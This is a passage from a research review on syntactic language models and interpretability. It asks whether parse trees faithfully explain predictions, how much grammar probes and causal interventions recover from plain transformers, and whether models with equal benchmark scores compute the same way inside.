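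The contrast between the tasks is also less clear than Yamaguchi and colleagues claim. They argue that k-Shuffle Dyck requires a network to find a specific earlier position, whereas Set only requires a record of which items have appeared. But a running count of open brackets is enough to predict k-Shuffle Dyck as well as possible, and Set requires the items in their original order, so the network has to work out where it is in the list. Warm-up on Set also made later training erratic, with general scores varying by 6 to 9 points between checkpoints, so its failure may have little to do with retrieval.

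Retrieval is still a more promising explanation than grammar, but the evidence for it is only correlational. A causal test would switch off the attention heads that copy from earlier text and check whether the pre-pretrained model loses its advantage.

Pre-pretraining kept its lead on general tasks without a clear advantage in grammar. Tree-generating models at a billion parameters showed almost the reverse pattern, keeping a small lead on grammar but doing no better on general tasks than a model with pauses. A method designed to teach grammar can therefore keep its benefit at scale even if grammar is not the reason it works.

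## Whether an explicit parse faithfully explains a model's predictions

Syntactic language models produce parse trees that people can read. If the tree shows why the model predicted a particular word, the model could be worth training even after a plain transformer matches it on every benchmark. But a model could also produce a sensible tree and base its predictions on something else.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

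Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning that played no part in the prediction.

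Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a model because its designers call it "inherently interpretable". Researchers had made this claim about attention weights, but later work cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg want such claims to face the same tests as any other explanation. The tests should not rely on human judgements of the explanation or on human-made correct answers, since both reflect what people think the model ought to do.

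A model's agreement with human-annotated parses reveals little about how it uses the tree to predict words. Sartran and colleagues used their models to choose among 300 candidate parses for each sentence of the Penn Treebank, then compared the choices with the human annotation. The Transformer Grammar scored 93.7 F1 and the flat-tree model 93.6, so both closely matched the annotation, even though only the Transformer Grammar has to follow the tree in its computation.

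The unfinished sentence *She kept the photos of the house that* could continue with *was* or *were*. The verb should be *was* if the relative clause describes the house and *were* if it describes the photos. A tree explains why a model expects *were* only if the model favours the tree that attaches the clause to *the photos* and expects *were* because of that attachment, so that the other tree would lead it to expect *was*.

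### What each design guarantees

In a Transformer Grammar, the tree affects the computation because the mask lets later positions access a finished phrase only through a single vector. But training determines what that vector contains, and in the higher layers it can include information from outside the phrase. Sartran and colleagues argue that storing such information there has little benefit, because later positions can get it more directly. This is a good reason to expect each vector to describe mostly its own phrase, but it doesn't guarantee it.

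Sartran and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that try to recover a property from a network's vectors. The probes easily recovered what kinds of parts a phrase has from the vector that composes it, and the larger constituents around the phrase from the vector at the next position, which predicts what follows. This is unsurprising, since these positions attend directly to the relevant symbols. The words in the phrase were harder to recover than in the flat-tree or plain model. A probe can show that a vector contains information about the tree, but not that the network uses it to predict a word.

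A flat-tree model has no mask, and Sartran and colleagues describe it as "free to use" the parse or not when it predicts words. Its brackets are ordinary tokens in the context, and the network learns how much to attend to them.

Some formats do not even determine a single tree. Wang and colleagues trained a model on closing symbols only, so that *Cats chase mice* becomes

Cats chase mice VP) S)

This line doesn't show where the verb phrase begins. At 100 million parameters, the model that uses this format had the highest SG score of all the models tested, 85.4 compared with 81.4 for the single-close model. So the format that scored best on this grammar test is less useful as an explanation.

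Even when the format is clear, the probability of a word does not depend on one tree. Given the words so far, x, the probability of the next word w is an average over the possible trees y:

p(w | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · p(w | x, y).

Suppose a model gives 60 percent weight to the tree that attaches the clause to *the photos* and 40 percent to the one that attaches it to *the house*. Counting only the two verbs, the probability of *were* is 80 percent under the first tree and 20 percent under the second. Its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. That is close to even, although either tree alone would strongly favor one verb. Someone who saw only the more probable tree would misunderstand why the figure is 56 percent.

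Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a single tree leaves out much of a sentence's probability. Their flat-tree model's perplexity was about 5 percent higher with one parse per sentence than with 300. Over 20 tokens, that difference compounds to a factor of about 2.7, so in a typical sentence of that length, the single parse has only about 37 percent of the 300 trees' combined probability.

The candidate trees usually come from a separate parser, so they may reflect the parser's analysis more than the language model's. On the SG suites, Wang and colleagues' models find their own trees, which are more plausible explanations of the models' predictions than the trees the parser supplies in the multiple-choice tests.

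The parser processes the whole sentence at once, so it also has information that the language model lacks. In *She kept the photos of the house that were in the album*, it can use *were* to attach the clause to *the photos*. The brackets before *were* then reveal that the verb will be plural. This tree is therefore not reliable evidence of how the model analyzed the words before *were*.

### Shuffled brackets and scoring rules

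To test whether the placement of the brackets matters, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on single-close sequences in which they had shuffled the structural tokens. The words stay in order, but the brackets no longer mark phrases:

(S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice

| Model | BLiMP | SG score | BoolQ | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.77 | 69.80 | 66.70 | 22.02 |
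| Single-close | 80.95 | 81.40 | 68.07 | 22.84 |
| Shuffled | 67.77 | 76.56 | 68.08 | 21.56 |

Shuffling lowers the BLiMP score by 13 points, but Wang and colleagues scored the shuffled model on the words alone and the single-close model by summing over up to 300 parses. The shuffled model was pretrained only on text with brackets, which may be why it scored below even the plain model. The 13-point drop therefore combines the effect of losing grammatical structure with the effect of an unfamiliar format.

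On the SG suites, they again tested the shuffled model on words alone, but this time it beat the plain model by 6.8 points. That is more than half of the single-close model's gain, even though the shuffled model never saw a correct tree. These are single pretraining runs, but they give some reason to doubt that phrase structure accounts for the whole SG gain.

On BoolQ, a set of questions about passages, the two models score the same after fine-tuning, about 1.4 points above the plain model. Extra positions alone don't seem to explain the gain, because the one-pause control scored only 62.0. Perhaps the labels help even in the wrong places, since they still indicate roughly how many noun phrases and clauses a text contains. A good BoolQ score is therefore no evidence that the trees explain the answers, though equal accuracy doesn't prove that the single-close model ignores its trees, as the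 two models may answer different questions correctly. For summaries, correct placement added 1.3 points.

Wang and colleagues also checked how much the chosen answer depends on the scoring rule. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks the candidate answer with the highest score, and a syntactic model's score can be calculated in two ways. The full score sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, including brackets. The terminal score sums the log-probabilities of the words only, but keeps the brackets in the context.

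Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −10 for its words and −6 for its brackets, and answer B has −11 and −3. The terminal score is higher for A (−10 versus −11), but the full score is higher for B (−14 versus −16) because B's phrase structure is more predictable.

On eight benchmarks with 17,691 questions in total, leaving the brackets out of the score raised the single-close model's average accuracy by 2.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 3.0) and the double-close model's by 0.6 points (−0.1 to 1.4). More individual answers changed than these averages suggest. For the single-close model, 7.5 percent of answers went from wrong to right and 5.3 percent from right to wrong, so at least one answer in eight depended on whether the brackets counted towards the score.

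An explanation of such an answer has to specify the scoring rule, because the same network with the same tree can give different answers under different rules. But the check does not show whether the tree influences the words, because even the terminal score uses word probabilities that the network conditioned on the brackets.

### Trees without grammar

Another way to test the role of grammar is to train models on trees that contain none. Zhao and colleagues trained two flat-tree models on trees with the same shape for every sentence of a given length. A left-branching tree adds one word at a time from the left, and a right-branching tree does the opposite:

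( ( ( Write an ) essay ) quickly )

( Write ( an ( essay quickly ) ) )

Sartran and colleagues did the same with labelled trees, for both a flat-tree model and a Transformer Grammar. They also reversed the order of the parts in each constituent while keeping the words in place. In this table of SG scores, the first column comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiment and the other two from Sartran and colleagues'.

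| Training trees | Flat, no labels | Flat, with labels | Transformer Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parses | 73.1 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Left-branching | 54.2 | 64.3 | 57.2 |
| Right-branching | 42.5 | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| Reversed parts | not tested | 57.3 | 53.9 |
| None (plain transformer) | 64.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 |

Models given wrong trees did worse than models given no trees in every case, so the extra positions alone cannot explain the benefit of ordinary parses. Sartran and colleagues suggest that a flat-tree model does worse than a plain one because, even if it can ignore the brackets, it still has to learn to predict them, which uses up some of the network's capacity.

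The search for trees at test time may also have contributed. In the SG tests, Zhao and colleagues normally allow at most three opening brackets in a row, but a left-branching tree for a five-word sentence begins with four. If they kept this limit, their left-branching model could not build the trees it had learned. But the right-branching model did even worse, although its trees never need two opening brackets in a row.

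All three kinds of wrong tree lowered the Transformer Grammar's score more than the flat-tree model's. With left-branching trees, for example, the Transformer Grammar lost 25 points and the flat-tree model lost 16. We would expect this if the mask forces a network to compute along the tree while ordinary attention lets it rely on the tree less. But every score comes from networks trained from scratch on different trees, so the results show that correct trees are useful for training. They don't show whether a trained model's prediction depends on the tree it is given.

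*On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) found that trees without grammar did no harm in tree-LSTMs, an older kind of network. A tree-LSTM merges neighbouring vectors along a binary tree until one vector represents the whole sentence. It is not a language model. A separate component uses the sentence vector to classify the sentence, compare it with another or generate text. The paper compared an automatic parser's trees with left-branching, right-branching and balanced ones (which repeatedly split the words in half) on ten tasks, averaging five runs.

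In the version where an LSTM first gives each word some context, the best of three grammar-free tree shapes matched or beat the parser's trees on nine tasks and was 0.1 points behind on the tenth. Choosing the best of three gives the grammar-free trees some advantage, but the gap was large when the network had to reproduce a sentence from its vector. On that task, right-branching trees scored 80.4 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 72.9 for parser trees and 67.0 for an ordinary two-way LSTM.

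Shi and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps between each word and the final sentence vector. A right-branching tree merges the first words last, so they pass through the fewest steps, and the generator needs those words first. They also found that the sentence vector was most sensitive to words near the start, which supports this explanation. So a tree can completely determine the order of a computation and improve the result for reasons unrelated to grammar.

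*Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2017) examined networks that learn their own trees while learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a varied set of these problems, the best one scored 69.5 percent, compared with 68.1 for a matching network trained to parse and 69.1 for an ordinary LSTM. But its trees matched the Penn Treebank no better than random trees did, with an F1 of 19.0 compared with 21.3 for the random trees. Different runs of the same network also produced quite different trees, with an average agreement of 49.9.

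These trees treat pairs such as *Kings frequently* and *we briefly* as constituents. They are faithful in the sense that they record exactly how the network merged its words, but a reader who applied ordinary grammar to them would wrongly conclude that *briefly* modifies *we*. A parser's tree in a flat model can have the opposite problem, making sense to a linguist but having little effect on the prediction.

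Williams and colleagues also gave fixed trees to a network of this kind. It scored 68.2 with a parser's trees and 68.0 with random ones. Without the layer that lets each word take in context before the merging starts, it scored 67.6 and 66.2. Each figure is the best of five runs, so the differences are uncertain, but they suggest that correct trees matter more when words can exchange information only through the tree, which is never the case in a language model with ordinary attention.

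The grammar suites test rules that depend on phrases, but a model can often classify a sentence without such rules. This may be why wrong trees hurt performance on the suites but not on classification. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring faithfulness by degree, separately for different models, tasks and kinds of input. By their standard, a tree could explain a model's choice of verb but be irrelevant to how it answers a question about a passage.

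### Swapping the tree while keeping the words

A more direct test would take one trained network and change the tree without changing the words. For the sentence about the photos, the clause can attach to *the photos*:

(NP (NP the photos NP) (PP of (NP the house NP) PP) (SBAR that

or to *the house*:

(NP (NP the photos NP) (PP of (NP (NP the house NP) (SBAR that

PP stands for a prepositional phrase and SBAR for the relative clause. Both lines contain eight structural tokens, so the network has the same number of positions to compute on. Any brackets between *that* and the verb are the same in both. For each tree T, we can then measure how strongly the network prefers *were* to *was*:

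r(T) = log [p(were | words, T) / p(was | words, T)].

The effect of the swap is r for the *photos* tree minus r for the *house* tree. If the odds in favour of *were* are 4 to 1 with the *photos* tree and 1 to 4 with the *house* tree, the effect is log 16, or about 2.8.

| Result of the swap | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The *photos* tree favours *were* and the *house* tree favours *was* | Evidence for faithfulness: the verb depends on the attachment |
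| The odds hardly change | Evidence against: the network predicts the verb without using the attachment |
| The odds change in the wrong direction | Evidence against: the brackets matter, but not in the way grammar describes |
| Both verbs become less probable by the same factor | Inconclusive: the network may simply find one bracket pattern unusual |

The expected result could still have a trivial cause, such as a learned association between certain brackets and plural verbs. Swapping which noun is singular and which is plural would test this. With *the photo of the houses that*, attaching the clause to the first noun should now favour *was*. With *the photo of the house that*, both nouns are singular, so changing the attachment should make little difference. Altering a part of the tree that has no bearing on the verb shouldn't change the odds much either.

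In a Transformer Grammar, the swap also changes the mask. With the *photos* tree, the network can access *house* only through the vector for *of the house*, but with the other tree, *the house* still has its own vector. Some change in the probabilities is therefore almost inevitable, so only a change in the right direction counts as evidence, whereas in a flat-tree model any change is informative.

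A successful swap would show that the prediction depends on the tree we supply, but not that the model would have produced this tree itself. To show the latter, we would need the model's own probabilities for the two trees before the verb appears, without help from a parser that has already processed the verb. Repeating the test on many sentences would give the kind of graded measure that Jacovi and Goldberg ask for.

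The swap could also help to decide between explanations of why trees improve grammar scores in models with ordinary attention. Wang and colleagues propose three, which could all be partly right:

- Learning to predict brackets may teach the network about phrases during training. The knowledge could then be in the network's weights, and swapping the tree might have little effect.
- The positions of closing symbols may gather information about the phrase that has just ended. In that case, the swap should change the prediction, and so should blocking attention to those positions.
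- Brackets may provide extra computation at the places where phrases begin and end. Moving them could then affect predictions in general, with no special tendency to favour the verb that fits the new attachment.

Wang and colleagues did not test these mechanisms. They say that testing the second and third would require intervening on the network's internal representations or attention patterns. For example, one could keep the clause attached to *the house* but replace the vectors at the symbol that closes *the house* with those from a sentence about *the houses*. If the network then shifted towards *were*, the closing symbol would be passing on the noun's number, even though the network could still attend to the word *house* directly.

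## How much grammar can be read out of plain transformers

Built-in parse trees make a model easier to interpret only if they reveal more than researchers can already find in a model without them. Plain transformers trained on enough text often come to favour hierarchical rules, so their internal vectors probably carry information about phrases. Researchers have recovered much of this information and have sometimes shown that the model uses it.

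### Tree distances between word vectors

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees in the vectors of BERT and of ELMo, an earlier recurrent model. They started with the number of links between two words in a dependency tree. In *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*, *store* is next to *was*, but the subject of *was* is *chef*. If *chef* attaches to *was*, *ran* to *chef*, and *store* to *ran*, then *was* is one link from *chef* and three from *store*.

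The structural probe is a matrix B that transforms the word vectors so that their squared distances match these counts:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j).

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's vectors for words i and j, and d(i, j) is the number of links between the words. Researchers fit B to sentences with human-made parses while keeping the network fixed. For a new sentence, they compute the distance between every pair of words and draw the tree that joins all the words with the shortest total length. They fit a second matrix so that the squared length of each word's transformed vector matches the word's depth in the tree, and use these depths to determine the direction of each link.

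Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, which included ELMo's word vectors before the network adds any context. The baselines matter because a probe trained on parses might learn to parse by itself, and then we could learn nothing about the network from its success.

The recovered trees are only approximate. In the examples from Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the subject and verb stay close in the tree even when several other nouns separate them in the sentence, but some of the trees attach *the* to a verb, which no parser would do. BERT's input included the verb in these examples, so they do not test whether BERT uses tree distances to choose between *was* and *were*.

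### Moving a verb into a relative clause

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information and measure the effect on the model's output. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues did this with BERT in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (2021), using sentences such as *The skater the officers love ___ happy*. The missing verb is outside the relative clause *the officers love*, so it should be *is*, to agree with *skater*. If BERT treated the verb as part of the clause, it should prefer *are*, to agree with *officers*.

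Ravfogel and colleagues' method, AlterRep, first locates the information about clause boundaries. They trained eight classifiers to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Each classifier used a direction in the vector space at right angles to the others. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where most verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to capture number as well.

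They then edited the vector h at the missing verb. Let w₁ to w₈ be the eight directions, each pointing towards "inside the clause", and let cₖ be the component of h along wₖ. The edited vector is

h⁺ = h_N + 4 · (|c₁|w₁ + … + |c₈|w₈),

where h_N is the part of h that has nothing to do with these directions. All eight classifiers now place the verb inside the clause. The later layers process the edited vector as usual. The factor of 4 makes the edit quite forceful, but other values gave similar patterns.

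Before the edit, BERT-base (the 12-layer version) gave the wrong verb a probability of about 8 percent when the two nouns differed in number. Editing layer 7 raised this probability by 14 percentage points, the largest increase for any layer. The opposite edit, which marks the verb more strongly as outside the clause, lowered the wrong verb's probability by at most 2 points overall, but by up to 16 points in sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb. Neither edit had a significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern.

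BERT therefore uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, though perhaps only in part. Even after the strongest edit, the wrong verb had a probability of only about 22 percent. BERT may also rely on other cues, or the edit may have missed some of the boundary information. The edit changed only one position in one layer, and linear classifiers may not find all of that information.

The classifiers detected the boundary accurately in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar predicts. A classifier can therefore detect information that doesn't affect the model's prediction, at least not in the form the classifier detects.

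### Features that carry the subject's number

AlterRep tests one piece of information that researchers choose in advance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to trace a whole computation in Pythia-70M, a plain transformer with 70 million parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus an error term for what the features miss. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "plural noun".

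To find the features that matter for agreement, they took pairs of inputs such as *The teacher* and *The teachers*. They estimated how much the model's preference for *are* over *is* would change if one feature took its value from the other input, and kept the features with the largest effects. The result is a circuit, a small set of connected features and error terms.

They then tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value. If m is the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, the score is

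faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)).

A score of 1 means the circuit alone accounts for the whole preference. Across four kinds of agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the preference, whereas circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison favours features, however, because each error term is a whole vector that can contain a lot of unexplained information. Removing the error terms from the model's main information pathway severely disrupted its performance.

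For sentences such as *The athlete that the managers like do/does*, Marks and colleagues interpreted a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some features detect the number of *athlete*, and others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. The boundary features help move the number to the end of the clause, where further features raise the probability of the matching verb form. The circuit is clear in grammatical terms, but its faithfulness is only 0.21. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold for including features, which made the circuit small enough to interpret but left out most of what determines the verb.

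Later research suggests that small agreement circuits also exist in other models and can be found without autoencoder features. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a sparse circuit captures most of the agreement behaviour of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. It also cites a finding that circuits built from a transformer's feed-forward activations can be as small as those built from autoencoder features. The advantage of features over neurons may therefore depend on which neurons researchers use.

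### What 337 studies found

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles, up to a cut-off date of July 2025, that tested the syntactic abilities of transformers. They recorded 3,074 results and divided the methods into behavioural tests (such as BLiMP), probes, and mechanistic studies of a model's components.

The behavioural evidence is strongest for formal syntax. On BLiMP, the median score was above 85 percent for every kind of agreement but below 75 percent for islands, quantifiers, argument structure and words such as *ever*. Probes recovered syntactic information in 85 percent of the 147 studies that used them, and 79 percent of the 140 mechanistic studies reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Both of these shares are based on the articles' own accounts of their results, and positive results are more likely to be published.

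Probes did about equally well across grammatical phenomena, although the models' test scores varied. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that probing does not reliably measure how well a model uses its syntactic information, a conclusion that fits Ravfogel and colleagues' results.

About 81 percent of the research was purely observational, so experiments like AlterRep are in the minority. English was the only language in 69 percent of the articles, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58 percent of the results. The review is therefore good evidence that transformers encode a lot of English grammar, but weaker evidence that researchers know how current models use it. Graichen and colleagues could not combine the mechanistic findings into a general account because the studies used more than 80 methods on many different phenomena.

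### Symbolic structures in larger models

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a formula that combines words with their positions in a structure could replace the internal vectors of language models. They studied seven models with roughly 1.5 to 27 billion parameters: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen3.

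Simply adding word vectors would give *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* the same total. The formula avoids this by multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role. Suppose *cats* is (1, 0), *dogs* is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a small grid, and adding the grids for the two nouns gives:

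| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *Cats chase dogs* | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| *Dogs chase cats* | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The full approximation of a model's vector E is

E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where the f's are word vectors, the r's are role vectors, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b convert the grid into a vector of the right size. The method, DISCOVER, learns all these numbers by matching the model's own vectors. The researchers decide in advance what the roles are.

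For all seven models, they approximated the vector at the full stop. A separately trained network could often reconstruct the whole sentence from the original vector, and for simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, it did equally well with the approximations. For more complex sentences, approximations based on each word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than those based on its syntactic role. So the structure that the seven models share at the full stop is closer to an ordered list of words than to a parse tree.

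The evidence for syntax comes from only one model, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues gave it six tasks: arithmetic, logic, running short programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the input with approximations that used task-specific roles, such as "adjective modifying the object". Accuracy fell by no more than about 2.4 points on any task.

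They then edited parts of these structures. To turn *The economists stopped the polite tourists* into *The polite economists stopped the tourists*, they subtracted the vector for *polite* in its old role and added the vector for *polite* in its new one. An edit succeeded if the model answered as though it had received the changed sentence. The average success rate was 90.3 percent across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks. In the present-tense task, the rate was 98.0 percent for moving adjectives, 95.8 percent for relative clauses and 89.2 percent for prepositional phrases.

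Such edits might only change a word's place in the sequence, so McCoy, Soulos and colleagues compared pairs like these:

- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.*
- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.*

In both sentences, moving *popular* to *librarian* takes it from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase modifying the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to a phrase modifying the object. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence should work on the other. The table gives the range of success rates across several such comparisons.

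| Sentences with | Edit designed for that sentence | Edit designed for the other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 94–100% | 0–7% |
| Relative clauses | 98–100% | 0–61% |

The edits clearly depend on sentence structure, although the results for relative clauses suggest that word order may also play a part.

These are the most accurate edits of grammatical structure described so far, but they come from artificial sentences and prompts that explicitly ask for a grammatical change, so they don't show that GPT-OSS relies on the same structure when it writes ordinary text. The model also may not use these roles at all, because a good approximation can contain distinctions that are absent from the model.

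### Ready-made trees and recovered structure

A syntactic language model produces a parse as it processes a sentence, without a probe. Recovering structure from a plain transformer takes much more work. To study a very small model, Marks and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders on about 2 billion tokens, and the analysis of GPT-OSS took just over 3,000 GPU-hours. Recovered structure also tends to cover only what researchers looked for, such as clause boundaries or whether a subject is singular or plural, whereas a parse covers the whole sentence. Both approaches usually depend on grammatical knowledge that people supply, through the treebank used to train a parser or the labels used to fit a probe.

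Researchers can test whether recovered structure influences the behavior of the model people actually use, which is its advantage over explicit trees. A model produces explicit trees only if it was trained to. If the deployed model is a plain transformer, training a second model with trees would at best show how that second model works.

Researchers can also test explicit trees causally, for example by swapping the tree while keeping the words. Until the tree passes such a test in a model with ordinary attention, it is only a convenient hypothesis about how the model works. Edits like those in GPT-OSS provide direct evidence.

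None of these studies compares an explicit tree with recovered structure on the same task, so the size of any interpretability benefit is unknown. For a fair comparison, researchers could train a plain transformer and a syntactic language model on the same text and test both on subject-verb agreement across relative clauses. They would move the clause boundary by changing brackets in the syntactic model and internal vectors in the plain transformer, then compare how often the verb changed to the grammatically expected form and how much work each method took.

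## Whether models with equal scores work the same way inside

A plain transformer that catches up with a syntactic language model on a benchmark may still work differently inside. If it does, the built-in bias has a lasting effect that scores cannot reveal. It is easy to confuse three claims about such a pair of models:

- They give the same outputs on the benchmark, question by question.
- They give the same outputs off the benchmark, including on kinds of sentence it does not contain.
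- They perform the same internal computation, so that we can match parts of one with parts of the other and get equivalent effects from equivalent changes.

Two models can have equal scores without giving the same answers or working the same way inside. If each gets 80 percent of a set of two-choice questions right, they could disagree on as many as 40 percent of them. Even models that agree on every input could compute their answers differently, just as one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table.

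### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large set of natural language inference problems. The copies all began with the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial values of the small classifier on top.

On new MNLI problems, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. Their outputs differed more on parts of HANS, the test that detects models relying on shared words. In one group of HANS problems, the model must decide whether *The doctor visited the lawyer* implies *The lawyer visited the doctor*. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. When the first sentence had a prepositional phrase, as in *The tourist by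 the manager saw the artists*, accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 percent, but on passives no copy scored above 4 percent.

McCoy, Min and Linzen did not examine the networks' internals. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies fall into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that treats a sentence almost as an unordered set of words. The groups occupy separate low-loss regions of parameter space. This suggests that the two groups learned different solutions, but it does not identify the computation that either group uses.

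A syntactic bias could make good grammar more consistent from run to run, even if it no longer raised the average benchmark score. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and that a stronger inductive bias would make the choice among them less arbitrary. They did not test this idea, and the evidence from syntactic language models is slight. In Sartran and colleagues' repeated runs, SG scores varied somewhat less among models trained on trees than among plain ones.

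### Two routes to the same answer

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, looked directly at the computation. A state space model, like an LSTM, carries a fixed-size memory along the sequence instead of attending to earlier positions. The researchers trained small two-layer networks of both kinds, and some hybrids, on a task called associative recall. The input is a list of keys and values followed by one of the keys, and the network has to produce the matching value:

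A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

Their version had 32 pairs per list and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. A model can solve it in at least two ways. In induction, the first layer copies the key C into the vector at 3. The second layer, working at the final C, then finds the position whose vector contains C and retrieves the 3. In direct retrieval, a single layer brings the answer straight to the final C.

To find out which method a network used, Arora and colleagues replaced the first C with another symbol, which made the right answer very improbable. They then restored the original vector at one position, between the first and second layers, and checked whether the right answer's probability recovered. Recovery at the value 3 indicates induction. Recovery at the final C means the first layer had already retrieved the answer, and recovery at the first C means the second layer retrieved it directly. The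 table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest networks.

| Network | Original list | Key replaced | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based (hybrid) | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba (state space) | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

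The restorations are almost all-or-nothing, which makes them unusually clear evidence that the mechanisms differ. Mamba's accuracy of 91.25 percent was close but not equal to the transformer's 100 percent. The difference in mechanism also predicts how the networks perform with only one layer. Induction in the transformer needs two layers, and a one-layer transformer failed the task, while a one-layer Mamba reached 96.25 percent.

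After examining Mamba's layers, Arora and colleagues conclude that it also performs a kind of induction, but within a single layer and with the information in an unexpected place. Each layer begins with a short convolution, which mixes a token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it. Without this convolution, Mamba could not learn associative recall at all. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the *next* key, so information about C ended up at F. The rest of the layer then used that information for retrieval.

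The second task, associative treecall, is closer to grammar. An artificial grammar generates a string of nested phrases, and the last symbol of each phrase is the parent of the others. The network sees the string and must name a symbol's parent, which may be several positions away. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every size. As before, the transformer and Based mainly used induction, while Mamba used direct retrieval.

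When Arora and colleagues removed the short convolutions, Mamba still learned this task, but it used two-layer induction instead, with the association stored at the value. It scored 93.4 percent, compared with 92.2 for Based. One small component can therefore determine which mechanism a network learns, even if the network can succeed without it.

Models with different mechanisms sometimes behaved similarly on new cases. When the researchers withheld a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs from training, every architecture did much worse on those pairs. The transformer scored 95.6 percent on familiar pairs and 68.1 percent on new ones. Overall, they found that induction did not generalize better than direct retrieval. A lasting difference inside a syntactic model might also have no practical benefit.

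All of these networks are tiny and learned only one task. The experiments show that architectures with similar scores can compute answers differently, but they don't show that large language models usually do.

### One algorithm or two

Whether two mechanisms count as different also depends on how closely we look. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks usually represented the numbers as points on circles.

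An ordinary clock face shows the two algorithms they describe. To add 10 and 3, the clock algorithm adds their angles, 300 and 90 degrees. The total of 390 degrees is a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. But the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, which can't identify the answer because it lies on every line.

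The two algorithms therefore give a candidate answer c different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. Networks make up for this by combining several circles with different spacings.

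Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with normal attention to one that always gave both inputs equal weight. Both answered every problem correctly. For the equal-weight network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the output scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. When they kept only three circles, the equal-weight network's accuracy fell to 91.4 percent, while the normal-attention network's stayed at 100 percent. Varying attention strength between the two extremes moved networks from one algorithm to the other, and some networks fell in between.

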